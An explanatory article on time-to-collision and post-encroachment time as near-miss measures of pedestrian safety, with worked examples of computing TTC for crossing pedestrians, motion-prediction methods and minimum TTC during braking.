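# Time-to-collision and post-encroachment time as measures of pedestrian safety around automated and human-driven vehicles

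## Why are near misses measured instead of crashes?

Time-to-collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) measure, in seconds, how close two road users came to colliding. Researchers compute them from the recorded movements of vehicles and pedestrians and use them to judge the safety of a crossing, a street design or a type of vehicle without waiting for crashes. Both are called surrogate safety measures because researchers use them in place of crash counts.

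Suppose a car approaches a zebra crossing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and a pedestrian steps into the road when the car is 20 metres away. If neither changed speed or direction, they would collide two seconds later, so time-to-collision (TTC) at that moment is 2.0 seconds. The driver brakes, and 1.5 seconds pass between the pedestrian leaving the spot where their paths cross and the car reaching it, so post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.5 seconds.

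An encounter is an event in which a vehicle and a pedestrian are close enough in space and time that a crash is possible. A conflict is an encounter that passes a stated severity threshold, such as a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds. Exposure is the opportunity for crashes, which researchers measure by the number of encounters, traffic volume or distance travelled.

### The weakness of crash counts

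Crash records have the most direct connection with safety, but they accumulate slowly. In *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, Johnsson (2020) points out that the quantity of interest is the expected number of crashes per year, which cannot be observed directly. The yearly count varies around it by chance. If a crossing has a long-run average of one pedestrian crash every two years, and crashes happen independently, about 61% of years will pass without a crash and about 9% will have two or more. If a redesign halves the risk, the share of crash-free years rises to about 78%. One crash-free year after the redesign is therefore almost no evidence that it worked, and by the time several years of data exist, the traffic has usually changed as well. There is also an ethical objection to a method that produces results only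 after people have been hurt.

Crash records are incomplete too, especially for pedestrians. Svensson (1998), in *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective*, notes that police statistics heavily underrepresent pedestrians and cyclists compared with hospital registrations. Police data also contain little about what the driver and pedestrian did in the seconds before impact, which engineers need to know to change that behavior.

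A new vehicle fleet has hardly any crash record. Svensson reproduces American and Finnish figures for an average human driver: one injury accident per 2 million km, one fatal accident per 40 million km, and one near-accident per 2,000 km. At those rates, a hundred cars each driving 20,000 km a year would produce one injury accident a year (with or without a pedestrian), one fatal accident every twenty years, and about a thousand near-accidents a year. The figures date from 1991 and are rough, but the thousandfold difference between injury accidents and near-accidents is what makes surrogate measures attractive.

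### From brake lights to computed indicators

Aviation researchers began using pilot errors and "critical incidents" as measures of safety performance in the 1940s. According to the manual *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (2018), a similar idea was circulating in road safety by the late 1950s. The first practical application came a decade later from General Motors, which wanted to know whether its cars performed differently at intersections from other makes. *Traffic conflict characteristics* (Perkins and Harris, 1968) defined a conflict by the braking, swerving, stopping or running by which a road user avoids a collision. In practice, observers counted brake lights and lane changes. The method was cheap, and two people could evaluate an intersection in three twelve-hour sessions. But drivers also brake for comfort or out of caution, and later users found that the method counted too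 broad a set of conflicts to track accidents well.

Two remedies appeared in the early 1970s. In Britain, Spicer graded conflicts on a five-step scale that ran from precautionary braking to emergency action followed by a collision. The British laboratory stopped recording the mildest grade after 1979, partly because its frequency had correlated only weakly with accidents. In the United States, Hayward's *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (1972) replaced the observer's judgement with a calculation of the time left until collision, based on vehicle movements measured from film. Swedish researchers, who began their conflict studies in 1973, kept human observers but trained them to estimate such times by eye. *An Updating of the Use and Further Development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, by Hydén, Gårder and Linderholm, describes the Swedish working hypothesis that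 conflicts above a certain seriousness have a distinct relation to accidents, so researchers who have measured that relation can calculate accident risk from a conflict count. Post-encroachment time (PET) followed in 1978.

Researchers from several countries met in Oslo in 1977 and agreed on a general definition of a conflict as an observable situation in which road users approach each other so closely that a collision is imminent if neither changes course or speed. Countries still used different techniques, and in 1983 teams tested eight of them together in Malmö. According to Svensson, the teams ranked severity similarly, and the lowest TTC during an event explained their shared ranking better than any other factor.

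Researchers were slow to apply conflict techniques to pedestrians. In a paper in *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Traffic Conflicts Techniques* (ed. Kraay, 1982), Güttinger complained that the techniques of Perkins and Harris, of Spicer, and of Hayward all left pedestrians out. He developed his own technique for child pedestrians in Dutch residential areas, where accidents were so scarce that even the worst of the 25 road sections he selected from municipal records had only five child-pedestrian accidents in five years.

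Software now does most of what the observers did. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that extract the paths of vehicles and pedestrians from roadside cameras, drones and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), then compute TTC and PET from those paths. When Johnsson analysed video from 26 signalised intersections in seven European countries, the critical events identified by the computer did not match those identified by human observers. Evidence that trained observers can recognise a dangerous situation therefore does not automatically support a computed indicator.

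### The severity pyramid

Researchers usually justify surrogate measures with a pyramid of traffic events that Christer Hydén of Lund published in 1987. Undisturbed passages form the wide base. Above them are potential conflicts, which road users settle early and smoothly; slight conflicts, in which someone takes controlled evasive action; and serious conflicts, in which the evasive action starts late and a crash could easily have followed. Accidents are at the tip. If the shape of the pyramid is known, an observer can count the frequent events and infer how many of the rare ones to expect.

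Svensson cites Swedish studies in which serious conflicts were 1,000 to 30,000 times as frequent as police-reported injury accidents. At a crossing with one such accident every two years, that would mean between one and forty serious conflicts a day, enough to study in a few days of observation. But the range is so wide that two sites with equal conflict counts could differ thirtyfold in accidents.

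Svensson then showed that the pyramid should be closer to a diamond. She included only events with a collision course, meaning that the two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction. She argued that the mildest of these events must be uncommon, because road users who are far apart have no reason to react to each other yet. Her data came from drivers and pedestrians at two signalised intersections and one without signals. She graded each interaction by the driver's or pedestrian's speed and by the TTC at the moment evasive action began. In every distribution, most interactions fell in the middle and few at either end, so the most frequent events are not necessarily the safest.

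The severity of most interactions also differed between sites. For vehicles driving straight ahead, interactions at the intersection without signals clustered in a narrow band of fairly high severity, while those at the signalised intersection spread over many milder levels. Svensson suspected that the second pattern is more dangerous, because frequent interactions of moderate severity keep road users alert, while a site where most interactions are mild leaves them unprepared for the occasional severe one. Three intersections are too few to establish this, but the possibility means that analysts cannot assume fewer moderate conflicts always make a place safer. Svensson and Hydén (2006), in *Estimating the severity of safety related behaviour*, further concluded that analysts should include normal behaviour, since both conflicts and crashes are too rare and exceptional for everyday safety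 work. Laureshyn, Svensson and Hydén (2010), in *Evaluation of traffic safety, based on micro-level behavioural data*, accordingly proposed ranking all encounters by severity.

Johnsson warns that a lenient threshold for conflicts includes so many ordinary encounters that the conflict count becomes little more than a measure of exposure. The count may still correlate with crashes, because busy places have more of both, but it would add nothing to a plain count of encounters. A useful surrogate has to identify the encounters that were more dangerous than the rest.

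### Does a near miss come before a crash, or instead of one?

Güttinger noticed that researchers who all used the word "conflict" placed it at different points in the sequence of events. For some, a conflict is a dangerous situation that comes before evasive action and ends in a collision if that action fails. Every crash of this kind therefore starts as a conflict, and the number of crashes equals the number of conflicts multiplied by the share of evasive actions that fail.

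Others define a conflict as an event in which an evasive action only just succeeds. A near miss in this sense cannot turn into a crash, because it is already over. It is an alternative outcome to a crash, and the numbers of near misses and crashes may not rise and fall together. Johnsson warns that some factor might be present in every collision and absent from every near miss. For example, if drivers looking at their phones tend not to brake at all, they cause crashes without adding proportionately to the number of near misses.

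Svensson defended the first view against the objection that two people who did not collide would not collide however often the same event was replayed. She agreed that this holds for any single conflict, but argued that analysts study many similar conflicts at one site, and that in a long enough series some will happen in slightly worse circumstances and end in injury. She also relied on Hydén's finding that accidents and serious conflicts overlap when plotted by speed and by the time remaining when evasive action began. This is evidence for a continuum, but it covers only the last moments before impact, because Hydén had little information about what led up to the accidents.

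TTC and PET do not fit the first model well. Johnsson observes that, as commonly used, both measure how an event turned out, not the conditions at its start. If a skilled driver brakes early, the values look safe even though someone might have died had the driver reacted more slowly.

Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, combine both views in one model. It has three parts: the initial conditions *u*, such as speeds, distances and reaction time; the evasive action *x*, such as how hard the driver brakes; and the outcome *y*, which depends on both. In the opening example, if the pedestrian freezes in the lane and the driver takes one second to react, the car travels 10 of the 20 metres before braking starts. Stopping in the remaining 10 metres takes a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. The minimum braking needed to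 avoid a collision is a natural measure of how severe the situation was.

Davis and colleagues then define a "close encounter" as an event without a crash in which the next weaker evasive action would have produced one. For situations of a given severity, the number of crashes per close encounter is

(probability of too weak an action) ÷ (probability of an action that is only just strong enough).

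If 1,000 drivers each have to brake at 5 metres per second squared or more to avoid a crash, and 100 brake just hard enough, one brakes too weakly and the rest brake harder, there is one crash per 100 close encounters. If ten brake too weakly and 100 still brake just hard enough, there is one crash per ten close encounters. Counting only close encounters would give 100 in both cases and miss the tenfold difference in crashes. Situations in which no action could have prevented a crash produce no close encounters.

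Crash rates can be extrapolated from near misses when the ratio between the two is known and stable, which depends on how people respond. An automated vehicle that brakes differently from human drivers would have its own ratio. Davis and colleagues attach a similar condition to extreme value theory, which uses the most extreme observations to estimate the probability of events rarer than any observed. If near misses and normal driving follow different distributions, a sample of normal driving will generally not be enough to predict crashes.

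A narrow escape may by itself reveal little about the risk of a crash, as a small worked example of five pairs of cars braking on an American motorway shows. One following driver braked at 2.0 metres per second squared when 1.9 was needed, and another at 5.3 when 5.2 was needed. The margins were about equal, but the model estimated that if each driver had braked as people did in surprise-braking tests, the first event would have had practically no chance of becoming a crash and the second a chance of about 14%. This is because almost anyone can brake gently, but far fewer people reliably brake hard. The model assumes that a stronger evasive action never makes matters worse, which is reasonable for one car stopping behind another but less obviously so for a pedestrian, who may run, hesitate or step back.

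### Risk of collision and risk of injury

All of this concerns whether a collision would happen, not how badly it would hurt someone. According to Johnsson, the risk of collision depends on closeness in time and space, while the risk of injury depends on the speeds, the difference in mass, the angle of impact and the fragility of the people involved. A car 10 metres away travelling at 5 metres per second has the same TTC, 2.0 seconds, as the car in the opening example, but a quarter of the kinetic energy per kilogram.

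Some methods try to account for both the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause. Observers using the Dutch conflict technique of the 1980s judged both, and *Estimation of the severity of safety critical events* adds vehicle mass and relative speed to a measure of the safety margin. In *Towards a Quantitative "Safety" Metric for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tejada and Legius multiply three probabilities to calculate the risk an automated vehicle faces over the next few seconds: that a hazard such as a collision arises, that the vehicle cannot avoid it, and that it causes severe injury or death if it occurs. They designed the injury term for the vehicle's passengers. For an encounter with a pedestrian, it would have to describe injury to the pedestrian, for whom the same impact is far more dangerous.

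## How is time-to-collision computed at a given moment?

An analyst computes time-to-collision (TTC), which Hayward proposed as a measure of danger, from the positions, speeds and directions of two road users at one instant and an assumption about how both will move from then on. Hayward assumed that both would keep their current speed and heading, according to Johnsson and Laureshyn's *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts* (2022). If the two would collide under that assumption, they are on a collision course, and TTC is the time remaining until they first touch. Otherwise, TTC is undefined, which software often records as infinity. The analyst repeats the calculation for every video frame, often 15 or 25 times a second, so one encounter yields a series of TTC values, possibly with gaps.

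Westhofen (2026), in *Criticality Metrics*, a catalogue of risk measures for automated vehicles, gives the definition in a general form:

TTC(*t*) = the smallest *τ* ≥ 0 at which *d*(*p*₁(*t* + *τ*), *p*₂(*t* + *τ*)) = 0, or infinity if there is no such *τ*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the predicted positions of the two road users and *d* is the distance between them. To use the formula, an analyst must choose what shape to give each road user and how to predict their positions. Either choice can change the computed time-to-collision for the same car and pedestrian.

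### Gap divided by closing speed

The simplest case is one vehicle following another in a lane. Only the distance along the road matters, and

TTC = gap ÷ (speed of the follower − speed of the leader)

as long as the follower is faster. A car travelling at 14 metres per second, 12 metres behind one travelling at 10, has a TTC of 3 seconds. The gap runs from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, start from the distance between the two front ends and therefore subtract the leader's length. An analyst who forgot to do so in this example would add more than a second to the result.

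If both cars travel at the same speed, TTC is undefined even when they are a metre apart, because they are not on a collision course. They would be on one as soon as the leader braked.

The same formula works for a pedestrian who is standing or walking along the lane. If the car is 20 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, TTC is 2.0 seconds for someone standing still, 2.3 seconds for someone walking away from the car at 1.4 metres per second, and 1.8 seconds for someone walking towards it at the same speed.

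One-dimensional TTC does not work for a crossing pedestrian. Someone walking straight across the road has no speed along it, so the formula gives 2.0 seconds whether the pedestrian will by then be in front of the car, still on the pavement, or on the other side. Salah and colleagues therefore recommend one-dimensional TTC for conflicts along a lane and a two-dimensional version for crossing paths.

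### Two footprints on crossing paths

The two-dimensional version requires each road user's footprint, which is the patch of ground they cover. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide drives at 10 metres per second, and its front is 20 metres from the line along which a pedestrian is walking. The analyst treats the pedestrian as a square with sides of 0.6 metres. The pedestrian is 3.5 metres to the side of the car's centre line and walks straight towards the centre line at 1.4 metres per second.

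The two footprints touch only if they overlap along the road and across it at the same time. Each direction gives a time interval during which they overlap.

The car's front reaches the near edge of the pedestrian's path after (20 − 0.3) ÷ 10 = 1.97 seconds, and its rear clears the far edge after (20 + 4.5 + 0.3) ÷ 10 = 2.48 seconds. The car therefore blocks the path between those two times.

The footprints overlap across the road when their centres are less than 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 metres apart in that direction. The pedestrian enters this range after (3.5 − 1.2) ÷ 1.4 = 1.64 seconds and leaves it on the other side after (3.5 + 1.2) ÷ 1.4 = 3.36 seconds.

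The intervals 1.97–2.48 and 1.64–3.36 seconds overlap, so the two road users are on a collision course. TTC is the start of the overlap, 1.97 seconds. In general, TTC is the later of the two starting times, if that is before the earlier of the two finishing times.

Repeating the calculation for other walking speeds gives very different results:

| Walking speed | Pedestrian is in the car's path | Car blocks the pedestrian's path | TTC | Predicted event |
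|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s | 2.56–5.22 s | 1.97–2.48 s | undefined | pedestrian passes just behind the car |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.30–4.70 s | 1.97–2.48 s | 2.30 s | pedestrian walks into the side of the car |
| 1.4 m/s | 1.64–3.36 s | 1.97–2.48 s | 1.97 s | front of the car hits the pedestrian |
| 2.4 m/s | 0.96–1.96 s | 1.97–2.48 s | undefined | pedestrian passes just in front of the car |

Researchers have written the same calculation in several ways. Behera and colleagues present a formula by Guo and others that computes one TTC lengthwise and one sideways, then takes the smaller. The lengthwise value counts only if the vehicles would also overlap sideways at that moment, and vice versa. In the example with the pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian's centre is 0.74 metres from the car's centre line when the front arrives, so the lengthwise value of 1.97 seconds counts.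 At 1.0 metre per second, the pedestrian is still 1.53 metres from the centre line when the front arrives, so the sideways value of 2.30 seconds applies.

The formula was made for vehicles changing lanes, and its overlap test sets only an upper limit on the sideways distance between them. For a pedestrian, the test also needs a lower limit. Without one, it would count a runner crossing at 3 metres per second as overlapping with the car, even though the runner would be well clear on the far side by the time the car arrived.

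*Two-Dimensional-Time-To-Collision* (Jiao, 2022), a free software package, divides a "distance to collision" by the relative speed. This treats the pedestrian as stationary and assigns all the relative motion to the car. In the example, the car then approaches at a slight angle at 10.1 metres per second and has 19.9 metres to go before the footprints touch, which again gives 1.97 seconds. The package processes a million pairs of vehicles in about seven seconds, so computing time is no reason to use a cruder method.

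When the road users do not move at right angles to each other, a rectangle's orientation also matters. Guo's formula assumes that both vehicles have the same heading. Behera and colleagues corrected this by projecting one vehicle's length, width and speed onto the axes of the other, then extended the method to lorries with trailers. In 30 simulated lane changes by such a lorry, their measure identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, compared with 7 for the existing formula. Orientation barely changes a pedestrian's footprint, which is about as long as it is wide, but it matters for a car turning across a crossing.

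### Points, circles and rectangles

Many methods simplify the footprint, and for pedestrians this can change whether a method finds a collision course. If a method treats the car in the example as a point at the middle of its front bumper and the pedestrian as another point, the car reaches the crossing point after 2.0 seconds and the pedestrian after 2.5. The two points miss each other, although the real bodies would collide.

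Jiménez, Naranjo and García (2013), in *An Improved Method to Calculate the Time-to-Collision of Two Vehicles*, give a similar case with two cars approaching a crossroads at right angles, each 10 metres from the centre. At 19 and 20 metres per second, the cars collide if modelled as 5-by-2-metre rectangles but not if modelled as points, which reach the centre 0.026 seconds apart. Collision warning systems that use points therefore count a collision if the two arrival times differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Jiménez and colleagues object that the result then depends heavily on that tolerance. They instead compare the times at which the corners of each vehicle reach and leave the places where the edges of the two paths cross.

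The pedestrian example shows that no tolerance would work for every walking speed. At 1.0 metre per second the points arrive 1.5 seconds apart and the bodies collide, but at 2.4 metres per second the points arrive only 0.54 seconds apart and the bodies miss each other. The car extends 4.5 metres behind the point on its bumper and not at all in front of it, so a pedestrian who arrives late can still hit it, while one who arrives early is soon clear of its path.

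Circles allow for size and keep the mathematics short. Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration*, use them for their baseline version of TTC. If **p** is the position of one road user relative to the other, **v** the relative velocity and *R* the sum of the two radii, the circles first touch after

TTC = [−**p**·**v** − √((**p**·**v**)² − |**v**|²(|**p**|² − *R*²))] ÷ |**v**|²

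The product **p**·**v** is negative while the two are approaching. If the expression under the root is negative, the circles never touch. A circle fits a car poorly because a car is much longer than it is wide. A circle large enough to contain the car in the example is 4.8 metres across, so it includes about a metre and a half of empty road on each side.

The rule can also miss collisions. In a study of turning motor vehicles and cyclists, Johnsson and Laureshyn counted a collision when the centres of the two came within 0.8 metres of each other. Half the width of an ordinary car is more than that, so the rule would not count a person walking into the car's side as a collision.

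For the pedestrian walking at 1.0 metre per second, these choices give three different results. TTC is 2.30 seconds with rectangles and 2.00 seconds with a circle around the car and a circle 0.6 metres in diameter around the pedestrian. It is undefined under the 0.8-metre rule, because the centres pass 1.27 metres apart. TTC values from studies that use different footprints are therefore not directly comparable.

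### Sensitivity to size and walking speed

In the example, the pedestrian is on a collision course at any walking speed between about 0.93 and 2.39 metres per second. At 1.17 metres per second or faster within this range, TTC stays at 1.97 seconds because the pedestrian is already in the car's path when the front arrives, so only the car's speed matters. Between 0.93 and 1.17, the pedestrian arrives after the front has passed, and TTC rises to 2.48 seconds as the walking speed falls. Below 0.93, TTC is undefined. Walking speed therefore has no effect on TTC over most of the range, but at the edges a change of a few centimetres per second can create or remove a collision course.

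The sizes assumed for the car and pedestrian can also determine whether they are on a collision course. At 0.9 metres per second, the pedestrian misses the car if it is 1.8 metres wide. If the analyst included the wing mirrors, making the car 2.0 metres wide, the two would be on a collision course with a TTC of 2.44 seconds. A van 6 metres long would also produce a collision course, with a TTC of 2.56 seconds. At 0.95 metres per second, shrinking the square that represents the pedestrian from 0.6 to 0.4 metres across removes the collision course. Errors in measured positions and speeds can also create or remove a collision course.

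Driving faster can even make TTC undefined, though few people would call the faster car safer. If the car in the 1.0-metre-per-second case drove at 11 metres per second instead of 10, its rear would clear the pedestrian's path after 2.25 seconds, just before the pedestrian got there.

TTC is undefined both for the pedestrian walking at 0.9 metres per second, whose footprint passes about 7 centimetres from the car's rear corner, and for a pedestrian standing on the pavement 3.5 metres from the car's centre line. To tell such cases apart, Westhofen lists two further measures: the smallest predicted distance between the two road users, and the time until they reach it. For the near miss, these are about 7 centimetres and 2.5 seconds. When the predicted distance is zero, the time to the closest encounter equals TTC. Westhofen also cautions that a close encounter is not necessarily critical, particularly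 at low speeds in towns, so the time is informative only together with the distance.

### Ways of predicting motion

All the calculations so far assume constant velocity, meaning that speed and direction stay the same. This assumption needs no information beyond the current frame. *The Influence of Motion Prediction Methods on Surrogate Safety Measures* (Mohamed and Saunier, 2013) reports that it is the usual method, often used without justification. The assumption works best over short times, on straight roads and for road users who have no reason to slow down.

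Assuming constant acceleration instead of constant velocity refines the prediction by accounting for braking. For the car 20 metres from a standing pedestrian, the constant-velocity TTC is 2.0 seconds however hard the car is braking. If the car is braking at 2 metres per second squared and the prediction continues that braking, TTC rises to 2.8 seconds. If it is braking at more than 2.5 metres per second squared, it stops before reaching the pedestrian and TTC is undefined.

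Assuming constant acceleration can also make the prediction worse. A pedestrian setting off from the kerb might gain speed at 1 metre per second squared for about a second, then walk on steadily. Extrapolating that acceleration for three seconds would predict a run at 3 metres per second. Johnsson and Laureshyn cite van der Horst (1990) for the point that simple additions, such as constant acceleration or a constant rate of turning, tend to make predictions less realistic. Behera and colleagues do use constant acceleration, but they justify it by the inertia of heavy lorries, which, unlike pedestrians, cannot change their acceleration quickly.

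Constant-velocity predictions are a particular problem for turning vehicles at crossings, because a driver turning into a side street often meets pedestrians who are crossing it. If a car turns at 5 metres per second along a curve with a radius of 10 metres, after two seconds it will be almost 5 metres from its predicted position. At the start of the turn, the prediction sends the car straight on past the side street, so the collision course with a pedestrian there may appear only when the car is well into the curve.

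Nick Zinat Matin and colleagues compute time-to-collision by assuming that the driver holds the steering wheel at a fixed angle and keeps constant pressure on the pedal. An earlier method by Ward and others included acceleration but kept its direction fixed, although that direction rotates with the car in a turn. The newer method has no simple exact formula, so the researchers wrote a search algorithm to find the collision time. In simulations and recorded traffic, it predicted collision times better than assuming constant velocity did, especially for turning vehicles. It still assumes that the turn continues, so it can be wrong when a driver has nearly completed a turn and is about to straighten the wheel.

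Other methods predict many paths instead of one. Mohamed and Saunier compared four approaches on video of 82 collisions and 213 conflicts between vehicles:

- constant velocity for a single point on each vehicle;
- "normal adaptation", with 100 paths per vehicle that contain small random changes in speed and steering;
- constant velocity for many points on each vehicle, which stand in for its size;
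- paths that matched the typical movements of traffic at the site.

The methods gave broadly similar TTC values when they gave any. Constant velocity for a single point produced the fewest values, so it is more likely to leave gaps in the record of an encounter. Normal adaptation produced the next fewest because small random deviations in both directions largely cancel out, which keeps the paths close to a straight line. The other two methods produced the most values, and their TTCs were also the lowest.

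Even these two methods gave different results for how serious the conflicts were. The lowest TTC during the event was under 0.5 seconds in 37% of conflicts when the researchers used many points, but in only 12% when they used typical paths. Some of the difference may come from counting the vehicles' size twice, because the study also treated any two positions within 1.8 metres of each other as a collision. Using typical paths produced no TTC for 7% of the actual collisions, compared with 2% using many points. The researchers attribute some of the discrepancies in crashes to the difficulty of tracking colliding vehicles on video. The study included no pedestrians, whose movements are harder to predict.

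### Using the paths that people take at a site

Most drivers follow the curve of the road and slow down for a turn, and most pedestrians head for the far kerb. An analyst can therefore predict a road user's movement by collecting the paths of people who met nobody on their way and assuming that the next person will move like them. Johnsson and Laureshyn did this for turning motor vehicles and cyclists at seven signalised intersections in Spain, the Netherlands and Denmark. At each site, an observer picked 50 undisturbed paths for each type of road user. The software then compared a new road user's last 1.67 seconds of movement with these paths and kept those that were within 0.75 metres on average as possible future paths.

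Combining every possible path of the vehicle with every possible path of the cyclist produces many pairs, some with a collision and some without. The share with a collision is the estimated probability of a collision course. A single TTC comes from a formula by Saunier and others, which averages the predicted times with the probabilities as weights:

TTC = Σ(*p*ᵢ × TTCᵢ) ÷ Σ*p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of colliding at point *i* and TTCᵢ is the predicted time until then.

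Suppose that 50% of pedestrians previously seen in the same position as the one in the example walked on at 1.4 metres per second, 20% slowed to 1.0 metres per second, and 30% stopped at the kerb. The probability of a collision course is 70%, and TTC, averaged over only those who kept walking, is (0.5 × 1.97 + 0.2 × 2.30) ÷ 0.7 = 2.06 seconds. If 99% had stopped and 1% had walked on at 1.4 metres per second, TTC would be 1.97 seconds, which looks slightly more urgent although a collision is far less likely. An averaged TTC is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the probability of a collision course.

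Johnsson and Laureshyn found that their comparison worked for road users who arrived undisturbed but failed for those already reacting to someone else, and that conflicts were more frequent in the second group. An example would be a pedestrian who has just waited for one car and then meets another.

Mohamed and Saunier also used multiple paths to estimate how easily a collision could still be avoided. They generated random combinations of braking, accelerating and steering within a car's physical limits, and calculated the share that would still end in a collision. This share reached at least 80% at some point in 41% of the crashes, compared with 3% of the conflicts. But in 17% of the crashes it never rose above 20%, so the drivers could have avoided the collision in many ways. Two events with the same TTC can differ greatly in how avoidable a collision is, for example when a pedestrian has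 room to step back in one and is between parked cars in the other.

The worst-case TTC in Westhofen's catalogue is at the far end of this range. It is the time to the earliest collision among all physically possible movements. The pedestrian walking at 0.9 metres per second has no TTC at constant velocity, but if the prediction allows for a sudden increase to 1.2 metres per second, the worst-case value is 1.97 seconds. The measure misses almost no dangerous situations, but it also flags many harmless ones, since nearly everyone on a pavement could step into the road. The catalogue recommends it mainly for filtering recordings.

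### Why pedestrians are hard to predict

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about two steps a second and can stop or turn within about one step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 7 metres and 1.4 seconds to stop, even when the driver brakes hard. Momentum therefore constrains the car's position over a two-second prediction more than it constrains the pedestrian's. In the example, the pedestrian is 2.3 metres, or about three steps, from the car's path. The TTC of 1.97 seconds depends on the pedestrian keeping the same pace and direction for all three steps. If the pedestrian looks up and stops after the first step, TTC becomes undefined even though the car's speed has not changed.

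The reverse can happen just as fast. When the car is 10 metres away, TTC is undefined for a pedestrian standing still 2 metres from the car's centre line, because a pedestrian standing there is not on a collision course. If the pedestrian then sets off at 1.4 metres per second, TTC is 0.97 seconds in the first frame of movement. A system that relied on TTC alone would have had no earlier warning. This is a serious limitation for a measure of pedestrian safety, because careful drivers watch for people who are about to step off the kerb.

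Westhofen rates TTC as suited to road vehicles but "sub-optimal" for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Westhofen also notes that TTC's validity falls considerably at intersections under most methods of predicting motion. Jiao warns that assuming constant velocity may not suit "slow and conscious interactions", which include much of the negotiation between drivers and pedestrians over who goes first.

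Better prediction helps only to a degree. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) trained neural networks on drone recordings from an intersection in Aachen, Germany. The networks received 1.6 seconds of a pedestrian's movement and predicted the next 2.4 seconds. The best network also used recent TTC values and the location of crossing areas. Its predicted position at the end of the 2.4 seconds was off by 0.49 metres on average. An average doesn't show occasional large errors, so the researchers also counted errors of more than a metre.

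An error of half a metre is good for predicting where someone will walk, but large for computing TTC. When the pedestrian in the example walks at 1.0 metre per second, the footprints overlap by at most 18 centimetres before the car has passed. The same error could put the pedestrian's predicted position well inside the car's path or safely behind the car.

Predicting movement is hardest once someone reacts. Until then, the paths of undisturbed people at the site are a sensible guide to what would have happened next. Those paths no longer apply after a pedestrian has jumped back or a driver has braked, and Johnsson and Laureshyn knew of hardly any models of how people move in a dangerous situation. They conclude that TTC is fairly reliable up to the start of the evasive action if the prediction uses undisturbed people's paths, but that later values cannot be trusted. The lowest TTC of an encounter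 often occurs after the evasive action starts.

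## How is a whole encounter reduced to one number?

Computing time-to-collision (TTC) for every video frame gives a curve for each encounter. To count conflicts or compare crossings, analysts reduce that curve to a single value, which can be its minimum, its value when someone reacts, its duration, the time it spends below a threshold, or the area between it and the threshold. These measures can rank the same encounters in opposite orders.

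Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and its front is 20 metres from a pedestrian who has stepped into its path and stopped there. At that moment the driver starts braking at 4 metres per second squared. The car stops after 2.5 seconds, 7.5 metres short of the pedestrian. At constant velocity, TTC is the gap divided by the car's current speed:

| Time since braking began | Speed | Gap | TTC |
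|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m/s | 20.0 m | 2.00 s |
| 0.56 s | 7.7 m/s | 15.0 m | 1.94 s |
| 1.0 s | 6.0 m/s | 12.0 m | 2.00 s |
| 1.58 s | 3.7 m/s | 9.2 m | 2.50 s |
| 2.0 s | 2.0 m/s | 8.0 m | 4.00 s |
| 2.4 s | 0.4 m/s | 7.5 m | 18.8 s |
| 2.5 s | 0 | 7.5 m | undefined |

Without braking, TTC (the gap divided by the speed) would fall by one second every second. When the car brakes, TTC drops only slightly at first, because the gap shrinks by about 5% every tenth of a second and the speed by only 4%. Soon the speed is falling proportionally faster than the gap, and TTC rises without limit as the car comes to a stop.

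### The lowest value

Minimum TTC is the lowest value that TTC reaches during an encounter, here 1.94 seconds. Hayward argued for it because it marks the moment when the two road users were closest to a collision. If the driver had released the brake at that moment and rolled on at the same speed, the collision would have happened 1.94 seconds later. Minimum TTC therefore describes how close the encounter came to a crash after everyone had reacted.

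For a car that brakes steadily towards a standing pedestrian, the minimum follows from two quantities: the braking rate *a* and the gap *m* that remains when the car has stopped. A car travelling at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so the current gap is *m* + *v*²/(2*a*). Dividing by *v* gives

TTC = *m*/*v* + *v*/(2*a*)

As the car slows, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Their product is always *m*/(2*a*), and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The terms are equal when *v* = √(2*am*), so

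minimum TTC = √(2*m*/*a*)

In the example, this is √(2 × 7.5 ÷ 4) = 1.94 seconds. It occurs when the speed is 7.7 metres per second and the gap is 15 metres, twice the final gap.

The formula holds only if the car was travelling at √(2*am*) or faster when braking began. For a slower car, TTC rises as soon as braking begins, so the minimum is the value at that moment. A car that approached at 5 metres per second and stopped in the same way would have a minimum TTC of 2.13 seconds.

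The initial speed does not appear in the formula. If two drivers approach at 30 km/h and 50 km/h, and both brake at 4 metres per second squared and stop 7.5 metres short, both encounters have a minimum TTC of 1.94 seconds. The faster driver had to start braking 31.6 metres away, and the slower one 16.2 metres away. Minimum TTC reflects neither this difference nor how much worse an impact at the higher speed would have been.

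The minimum TTC depends only on the ratio of the final gap *m* to the deceleration *a*, so a calm stop close to a pedestrian can have the same minimum as an emergency stop farther away. A driver who brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared and stops 2 metres short has a minimum TTC of 1.41 seconds, as does a driver who brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared and stops 7 metres short. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, an analyst would count both as conflicts, although the first driver may just be giving way at a zebra crossing.

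When a driver slows down for a pedestrian without stopping, the driver may control the minimum time-to-collision. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a human driver who brakes so that distance divided by speed stays above about 2 seconds while the pedestrian crosses the car's path. By that standard, the 1.94 seconds in the example is close to what ordinary yielding would produce.

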